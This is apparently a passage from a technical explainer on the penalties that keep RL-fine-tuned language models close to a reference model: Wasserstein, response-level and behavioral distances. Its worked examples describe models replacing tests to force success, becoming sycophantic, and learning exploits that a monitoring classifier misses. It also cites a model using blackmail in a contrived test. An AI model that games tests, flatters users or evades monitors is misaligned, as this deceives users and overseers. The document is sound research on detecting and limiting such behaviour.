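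1. Set every u and v to 1.
2. Adjust each u_i so that the amounts for token i add up to π(i).
3. Adjust each v_j so that the amounts for token j add up to π_ref(j). This slightly upsets the totals from step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, for at most 10 rounds in the summarization task and 50 in the dialogue task.

The penalty on token i is φ_i = ln(u_i)/λ, known as a dual variable. It measures how quickly the distance grows as the policy moves probability to that token. For policy A, without the entropy term, φ is 0.2 higher for "kitten" than for "cat", which is the cost of moving between them. The trainer subtracts β·φ from the reward for each sampled token, just as it would subtract β times the log ratio under a KL penalty. Step 2 shows how similar the two penalties are:

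φ_i = (1/λ) · ln( π(i) / Σ_j exp(−λC_ij) · v_j )

The denominator replaces the token's own reference probability with a sum to which tokens close in meaning contribute. "Kitten" can therefore get a small penalty because the reference model gives a high probability to "cat". Na and colleagues print φ with a minus sign, which conflicts with their derivation. *WASD*, a follow-up by Na, Shin and colleagues (2026) on training small models to imitate larger ones, has a plus sign.

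The follow-up also points out that, because of the entropy term, the regularized distance is smallest when the policy is a blurred copy of the reference rather than an exact match. In the blurred copy, each token shares some probability with its neighbors. With λ = 100, a neighbor at distance 0.1 gets only about 1/22,000 as much as the token itself, so the blur matters only for extremely close tokens. *WASD* removes this blur by subtracting half of each distribution's regularized distance to itself.

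The penalty φ also seems to be less accurate for long responses, because it omits a part of the distance that Na and colleagues treat as constant. The gradient is still correct at a single position, but the omitted part depends on the preceding text, which includes the tokens the policy has already generated. The training signal for those tokens may therefore misrepresent the distances at later positions. A KL penalty in the reward doesn't have this problem, because its log ratios average to exactly the KL divergence.

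Two shortcuts keep the method fast. The software keeps only the 512 nearest neighbors of each token and treats all others as infinitely far away. At each position, it also keeps only the sampled token and the 128 most probable tokens under each policy, and pools the rest into one placeholder. This leaves at most 258 entries instead of the whole vocabulary. A thousand training steps took 4.59 hours instead of 4.48, or 2.5% longer, but peak memory use rose by 23%.

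### Results against KL

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. For each penalty, they tried a range of coefficients and reported the best model. GPT-4o compared pairs of outputs, judging summaries on relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, and dialogue on helpfulness. They measured each win rate on 50 prompts and repeated the procedure five times.

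| Penalty | Win rate against KL, summaries | Win rate against KL, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.608 | 0.616 |
| Chi-squared | 0.540 | 0.344 |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 0.304 | 0.524 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.204 | 0.424 |
| Total variation | 0.052 | 0.376 |
| KL in the reverse direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 0.040 | 0.564 |

Only the Wasserstein penalty beat KL on both tasks. With 250 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.03, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain these wins. But the reported margins of error cover only repeated evaluations, and another training run might have given a different result.

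The advantage was smaller with other models and tasks. With Gemma-7B, the win rate on summaries was 0.532, too close to 0.5 to rule out a tie with a sample of this size. A 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model had a win rate of 0.560 on dialogue. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversation scored out of 10, the Wasserstein model got 4.27 and the KL model 4.00, but the α-divergence model got 4.26 without using any information about meaning. In programming, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8% of 5,000 problems with the Wasserstein penalty, 8.3% with KL and 7.8% before reinforcement learning.

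The result also depended on the number of Sinkhorn rounds. On summaries, cutting the number from 10 to 5 lowered the win rate against KL to 0.328, and raising it to 30 lowered the win rate to 0.536. The method still beat KL with the other settings that Na and colleagues varied.

### How much the penalty differs from KL

During training on summaries, the Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.917. The Wasserstein penalty tended to be milder, rising by about 0.58 units for each unit of the KL penalty with both on a common scale.

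The formula for φ suggests one reason for the high correlation. Among the ten most probable next tokens, the average distance between embeddings was 3.6 to 3.8 in the summarization models. If the costs were on the same scale, a neighbor's weight exp(−λC) would typically be below 10^−150, and each token would in effect be compared only with itself. Ten Sinkhorn rounds would then give

φ_i = (1/λ) · [ ln π(i) + 9 · ln( π(i)/π_ref(i) ) ]

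Multiplied by their β of 0.05, the second term becomes 0.0045 times KL's log ratio, close to the 0.005 coefficient in the KL run. The method would be nearly a KL penalty, except for the closest pairs of tokens. This is a calculation from the published settings, and some evidence counts against it. Na and colleagues report that the iteration stabilized in the dialogue task, which would not happen if neighbors contributed nothing.

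They also show an example where the penalties clearly differed. When asked for the largest fair in Massachusetts, the trained model began, "The largest fairs in Massachusetts include". The KL penalty on "fairs" was large, but the Wasserstein penalty was small, even though the plural turned an answer that should have named one fair into a list.

*WASD* better tests whether the costs help because they reflect meaning. It trained a small GPT-2 model to imitate a larger one and scored the small model's answers by their overlap with reference answers. The average score was 23.9 with costs based on embeddings, 23.5 with those costs shuffled among tokens, and 22.1 with all costs equal. Shuffling removed most of the lead over the best earlier method, which scored 23.4, so most of that lead came from real similarities between tokens. The reinforcement learning experiments had no shuffled control,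 so it is uncertain how much of their gain came from meaning.

### Opposites that lie close together

Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". In GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, the nearest words to "small" include "tiny" and "little" but also "large" and "big", according to *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019).

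Language models have a similar problem. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared synonyms and antonyms in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, barely separated the two groups. The evidence is less clear for input embeddings, which Na and colleagues used, because Pythia's showed a modest difference that disappeared in later layers.

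A Wasserstein penalty may therefore be smallest for some of the substitutions that matter most, though this is an inference, since Na and colleagues did not report token distances for such pairs. Suppose a user asks whether two drugs are safe together, and the reference begins with "No" 99% of the time and "Yes" 1% of the time. A policy that reverses these rates has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats. If the token distance between "No" and "Yes" is 0.2, the policy's Wasserstein distance from the reference is about 0.2. If the policy instead moved the same probability to "Combining", as the start of a full sentence with the same warning, and the token distance was 1, the Wasserstein distance would be about 1. The penalty for rewording the advice would then be about five times the penalty for reversing it.

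Better token distances could reduce this problem. Diera and Scherp trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and the best one for Llama recognized antonyms with 98% accuracy, so the activations contain information that a plain distance does not use. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, likewise found that stricter similarity thresholds often failed to keep Turkish opposites apart, while a classifier trained on labeled pairs did much better. Counter-fitting, an older technique, uses word lists to push opposites apart in the embedding space.

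Na and colleagues' method accepts any cost matrix, so a developer could use such corrections. But a fixed matrix can't account for context. Changing "two" to "ten" may be harmless in a story but dangerous in a prescription. If a policy changes "do not take" to "do take", the relevant matrix entry is the distance between "not" and "take", which aren't opposites even though the change reverses the instruction.

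Developers can also keep KL and weight it by meaning. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reduced the KL penalty by 30% on words that express emotion, because ordinary training had made summaries blander. This reduced the drift in sentiment by 18% to 22% without reducing accuracy on a standard measure of word overlap. A developer concerned about safety could instead increase the penalty on negations, numbers and doses, while keeping KL's protection against improbable tokens.

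### Penalties on whole responses

Even with a perfect measure of how similar tokens are, Na and colleagues' penalty compares the policies one position at a time, given the same preceding text. "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris" begin with unrelated tokens, so a harmless rewording can incur a large penalty. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher shows the opposite problem, where bad behavior incurs only a small penalty, because after a few empty turns the two models' next-token distributions are close by any measure of distance. Na and colleagues measured response quality and did not test the method on reward hacking, where a more lenient penalty could be a disadvantage.

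Some recent methods compare whole responses instead. *OTROPE* (2026) computes a Wasserstein distance between embeddings of complete prompts and responses, but uses it to estimate a policy's performance from existing data, not to restrain training. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the reference model makes minimal corrections to the policy's outputs, and the constraint strengthens when the outputs need more correction. Policies trained this way earned higher rewards while staying coherent, even when they moved far from the reference. The method would stop a fluent exploit only if the reference model corrected it.

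Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested a response-level penalty directly on reward hacking. They trained a reward model to compress each response into a representation that keeps mainly what matters for human preferences. They then measured how far each new response lay from the reference model's responses in this space, using the Mahalanobis distance:

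D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here, s is the representation of the new response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference model's representations. A deviation increases D more in directions where the reference model's responses vary little. The trainer subtracts a multiple of D from the reward.

GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, or wordy and repetitive. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, hacked responses were much farther from the reference model's responses than normal ones were. GPT-4 also compared models trained with the new penalty to models trained with a KL penalty and the same reward model. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the models trained with the new penalty won 51% to 62% of comparisons. On prompts that tested harmlessness, they won 30% to 33%, lost 24% to 28%, and tied the rest.

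The method depends heavily on the representation space and the type of distance used. In an ordinary reward model's representations, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Even in the compressed space, straight-line and cosine distances failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones.

The penalty also doesn't limit how often the policy gives ordinary responses, because it applies only to unusual ones. If the reference model already agrees with many of users' wrong claims, agreement probably doesn't count as unusual, so a policy could agree with all of them with little or no extra penalty.

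## Distances computed from what the model does

Developers usually object to what a trained model does, such as replacing tests or agreeing with a patient's mistake, rather than to the particular tokens it uses. A behavioral distance compares two policies by what they do. The developer uses some procedure to describe each response, or each whole episode, with a category, a score or a list of numbers, then compares how often the two policies produce each description. Miao and colleagues' penalty on unusual responses partly fits this approach, since it describes whole responses but doesn't track how often the policy gives each ordinary one.

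### Choosing categories and weights

Sorting outputs into categories can never raise the KL divergence. The split of KL for a single event extends to any number of categories:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL_cat + Σ_k q_k · KL_k

Here KL_cat compares how often the two policies' responses fall in each category, q_k is the share of the trained policy's responses in category k, and KL_k compares the two policies' responses within that category. None of these terms can be negative, so KL_cat is at most the total KL. A behavioral measure is useful because it leaves out differences that the developer doesn't care about and can weight the rest by importance.

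Suppose a developer sorts a model's programs into honest solutions, failures, and forced successes, which pass only because they replaced the tests. The developer also gives each category a harm weight. A failure gets 1 because the user can see it, and a forced success gets 10 because it misleads the user.

| | Harm weight | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
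| Forced success | 10 | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Failure | 1 | 79% | 19% | 69% |
| KL over the categories | | 0 | 0.84 nats | 0.17 nats |
| Average harm | | 0.89 | 0.29 | 1.79 |

Policy A, which has learned to program, has five times the KL divergence of policy B, which has learned to cheat. Chi-squared divergence also ranks A as farther from the reference model, at 2.3 compared with 1.0 for B. But average harm falls by 0.60 under A and rises by 0.90 under B. The change in harm can be negative, so it isn't a distance, but the sign is useful to a developer who wants to penalize only changes for the worse.

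The KL depends on the choice of categories as much as on the weights. If the developer merges honest solutions with failures and tracks only forced successes, A's KL drops to zero and B's stays at 0.17 nats. If the developer instead merges honest solutions with forced successes, as an ordinary pass rate does, B's KL drops to 0.03 nats and the cheating looks like a small improvement in programming.

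As with the coding agent's files, a limit on categories can be much tighter than a limit on tokens. A limit of 0.05 nats on forced successes would rule out policy B without restricting variable names or comments.

### Behavior embeddings

Categories treat any two different behaviors as equally far apart. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) describes an early alternative, which represents behaviors as points in a space and compares policies by the Wasserstein distance between their distributions over that space. For a walking robot, the point might record where each episode ended, so two policies that reach the same place with different leg movements would have a distance of zero.

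One can also compute the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving probability, by searching for a score function:

W = max over f of ( E_π[ f(b) ] − E_{π_ref}[ f(b) ] )

Here b is the behavior, and the values of f for two behaviors may differ by at most the distance between those behaviors. The best f gives high scores to behaviors that the trained policy shows more often than the reference and low scores to those it shows less often. Pacchiano and colleagues learned such scores during training and used them to steer a policy toward desired behaviors or away from undesired ones. Their two algorithms, one based on policy gradients and one on evolution strategies, outperformed existing methods in various difficult environments.

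In the programming example, suppose an honest solution and a failure are a distance of 1 apart, and a forced success is a distance of 10 from either. Policy A moves 60% of the probability a distance of 1, so its Wasserstein distance from the reference is 0.6. Policy B moves 10% a distance of 10, so its Wasserstein distance is 1.0. Policy B, which cheats, is now farther from the reference than policy A, though policy A's improvement still counts as a departure.

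Later penalties for language models share parts of this design. Na and colleagues use Wasserstein distance, and Miao and colleagues embed whole responses, but neither method compares two distributions of behavior. Such a comparison would detect when a model goes from agreeing with 30% of wrong claims to agreeing with all of them, because 70% of the probability would have moved from disagreement to agreement.

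### How trait rates change during training

A trait rate is the share of a model's responses that show some trait, such as flattery. Measuring it before and after training shows that the model changed, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It is meant to find the cause of a misaligned trait so that developers can address it, and is not itself a penalty. The paper verifies the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

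*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy mathematical model, describes a trade-off between the diversity of training tasks and how common reward-seeking reasoning is before training. In this model, even reasoning that starts out rarer can dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, address the same question with a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let s be the score that a response gets for some trait, and let T be the average score under the current policy. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. Then the change in T is

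ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ ω · Δs ]

The covariance, or selection, is positive if the update favors responses that have the trait. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given response. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission can matter for traits measured inside the network, where training may change how the model represents a concept.

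A trait can become more common even if it isn't rewarded directly. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a table, and 60% of the answers with tables are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and halves the probability of every incorrect answer, the share of answers with tables rises from 50% to 55%.

The equation also holds with the reference and the trained policy in place of the two successive versions of the model. The change in a trait's rate is then the covariance, over the reference's responses, between the trait and the ratio π/π_ref. A divergence measures how widely this ratio varies, but not whether it varies with the trait. Two policies can therefore have the same divergence from the reference even if one has changed how often it uses tables and the other has changed how often it lies.

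The chi-squared divergence is exactly the variance of π/π_ref over the reference model's responses. If the divergence is 1, a trait found in 1% of the reference model's responses can appear in at most 11% of π's responses, by the same inequality that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their proof.

Soubki and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt also reported another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. In different runs the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control had no suggestions. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions each and calculated how much more often it picked a wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer.

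Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. With less accurate suggestions, or none, the effect was near zero at the end of training. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

It is debatable whether sycophancy "hitchhiked" here. The questions had four options, so following a suggestion that was right half the time was better than guessing. Training therefore rewarded agreement in practice, even though agreement was not part of the reward function. The medical task of Wong and colleagues created a similar incentive, because agreeing was a good strategy for a model that knew little medicine.

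In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it learned to solve grade-school math problems. They trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, which made the transmission term zero. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change came within the first three to five updates. The training included a small KL penalty, which did not prevent these shifts. The predicted and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98.

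The Price equation is true by algebra, so that agreement shows only that a few thousand samples can estimate its terms well. The experiments don't show that anyone can forecast a trait's rise, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes after they happen. For an unwanted trait, they suggest subtracting λ·s from the reward, but they did not test this.

### Telling a new behavior from gradual drift

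Comparing the two directions of KL can help a developer who cannot list the unwanted behaviors tell whether a policy has drifted gradually or has adopted a kind of output that the reference almost never produces. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the direction used in most penalties, averages the log ratio over the trained policy's outputs. KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages the opposite log ratio over the reference's outputs. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, call the first "reverse" and the second "forward", but some papers swap these names.

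The table shows both directions for a policy that produces some behavior in half of its responses and otherwise writes like the reference.

| Base rate of the behavior | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.51 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 nats | 0.69 nats |

KL(π ‖ π_ref) keeps growing as the behavior gets rarer under the reference. KL(π_ref ‖ π) levels off because it averages over the reference's outputs, which almost never include the behavior, so it reflects only that everything else has become half as probable. If a policy instead shifts a normal distribution slightly to one side, as in the simplified insulin example, the two directions are equal. A KL(π ‖ π_ref) much larger than KL(π_ref ‖ π) therefore suggests that the policy is producing a new kind of output. If KL(π_ref ‖ π) is much larger, that suggests the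 policy has stopped producing some of what the reference produces.

Li and colleagues instead used this difference to decide which of several rewards to trust. Developers often combine a main reward, such as correctness, with a secondary one, such as brevity. When Li and colleagues averaged the two for Qwen3-1.7B, the model learned to reply with a bare guess of about 9 tokens. It solved 14% of math problems within four attempts, compared with 48% when trained on correctness alone.

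To choose the reward that should take priority without being told which one is correctness, they followed four steps:

1. Train a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps.
2. Have each copy answer 256 new prompts, and compute its KL(π ‖ π_ref) per token.
3. Give priority to the reward whose copy moved least.
4. Train the original model on all the rewards, but count the others only when a response satisfies the chosen one.

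With this rule and a brevity reward, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% under simple averaging and 63% when trained on correctness alone. Its responses were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone.

The drift test selected correctness in every setting. The copies trained on secondary rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as those trained on correctness on math, and 12 to 21 times as far on programming. KL(π_ref ‖ π) was much less useful, with ratios of 5 to 13 on programming and 0.2 to 2.8 on math. For Qwen3-4B on math, it wrongly ranked the copy trained on brevity (0.15) as closer to the original than the copy trained on correctness (0.68). This is probably because this direction of KL is computed on the original model's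 long responses. Once a long solution is under way, even a model trained to be brief may continue it much as the original would.

The choice of correctness over brevity may depend on measuring KL per token. Li and colleagues divide by length because a model trained on brevity may stop after 9 tokens, while one trained on correctness writes hundreds. If the lengths were 9 and 310 tokens, the correctness model's responses would be 34 times as long. The brevity model would then have the smaller total KL even with 23 times the KL per token, so using total KL would reverse the choice. Total KL is the right quantity for determining what a budget permits, but here it would mainly reflect response length.

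The test can also miss harmful outputs, because it detects only improbable ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward, and they assume that at least one reward has no shortcut that is rare under the original model. A shortcut that is common under the original model would mislead the test. If the original model agrees with 30% of patients' wrong claims and answers 25% of such questions correctly, always agreeing requires 1.2 nats of drift and always being correct requires 1.4. For responses of equal length, the test could therefore choose the reward for agreement.

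### Finding behaviors that nobody listed

Trait rates and harm weights require someone to name the behavior first. Software can propose the categories instead. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach on 81,000 transcripts of AI auditors, models that question another model to uncover hidden behavior. A small model summarized each auditor's strategy in a paragraph. Software then grouped similar summaries, and the groups were labeled by how they differed. This produced 14 types of strategy, and Rosu and Wang tracked each type's share during training.

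A developer could apply the same procedure to a mixture of responses from a reference model and a trained model, then read examples from any group whose share had changed. With 10,000 responses from each model, the standard error of the change in a group with a 5% share is about 0.3 percentage points, so a one-point change would be detectable. A behavior found in one response out of 10,000 would probably not form a group. A summary can also leave out an important detail, such as a single deleted test in a long and otherwise ordinary coding session.

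Another way to search is to train a model as an auditor. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to investigate models whose instructions contained a hidden behavior. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely reported hidden behavior in models that had none. It also worked on models that had learned their hidden behavior through fine-tuning. Unlike a fixed set of test prompts, this kind of auditor can follow up on a suspicious answer.

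Comparing models can also reveal where a behavior came from. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Unlike other models, it expressed negative emotion, got confused about dates, and used blackmail in a contrived test. By comparing Gemini's training with that of Olmo, an open model, they traced the date confusion and blackmail largely to the teacher model that had written the fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher removed both behaviors, but leaving the prompts out of training did not.

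Relying on a list of bad examples is risky. Engels and Nanda found that filtering out training responses with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly. One of their hypotheses is that the filter misses very mild versions of the trait and the model generalizes from them. Williams and colleagues suspected the same of their therapy chatbot.

### Classifier errors and exploitation

Even with the right categories, a classifier will mislabel some responses. Suppose it catches 90% of forced successes but also flags 1% of other responses. If forced successes rise from 0.1% to 1% of responses, the flagged share rises only from 1.1% to 1.9%. The KL over the two categories is 0.014 nats with correct labels but 0.002 with the classifier's labels. Like merging categories, classifier errors can lower this KL but can't raise it, so a large measured difference between two models is real if the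 same classifier labeled both and the sample was big enough. But a small measured difference doesn't show that the models behave alike.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. In this example, subtracting the 1% false alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by 0.89 (the 90% detection rate minus the 1% false alarm rate) gives the true rates. The correction fails if training changes the error rates, which could happen if the trained model words its exploits differently. People therefore need to check fresh samples from that model.

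Harm weights make sampling errors worse. If a behavior has a weight of 1,000 and occurs once in 10,000 responses, it adds 0.1 to the average harm. In a sample of 10,000 responses, one more or one fewer case changes the estimate by the same amount. Importance sampling reduces this problem, as does testing on prompts likely to trigger the behavior.

A classifier is most vulnerable when training uses its output as a penalty. Suppose a model cannot solve a coding problem honestly but can gain 3 points by replacing the tests, which the reference model does in 0.09% of attempts. A classifier catches 99% of these exploits and subtracts 3 points for each, which cancels the gain, but the exploits it misses still earn the full reward. With a KL coefficient β of 0.4, the optimal policy raises the ratio of missed to caught exploits by a factor of exp(3/0.4), or about 1,800. The classifier would then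 catch only 5% of the policy's exploits.

The behavioral penalty would still help in this case if the KL penalty stays strong. Without the classifier, the optimal policy would replace the tests in about 62% of attempts. With it, the rate would be 1.7%, because the exploits that the classifier misses have a base rate of only 1 in 110,000 and the KL penalty limits how far that rate can rise. At β = 0.001, the policy would use these exploits in almost every attempt. A behavioral penalty can therefore complement a KL penalty, but a β of 0.4 may also slow honest learning.

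Rosu and Wang first trained auditors on behavioral scores that rewarded them for how concerning their findings looked, or for correctly naming the hidden behavior. The auditors learned to exploit these scores by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. The results held up better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with no hidden behavior to keep false accusations rare. Comparing investigations makes it harder to win by exaggeration alone, but the judge can also have blind spots.

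Developers can also keep some behavioral measures out of training and use them only for checks. In the coding example, a second classifier that makes different mistakes could catch many exploits that the first one misses. It would stay useful unless the developer kept adjusting the training until its warnings disappeared, which would select for exploits that both classifiers miss.
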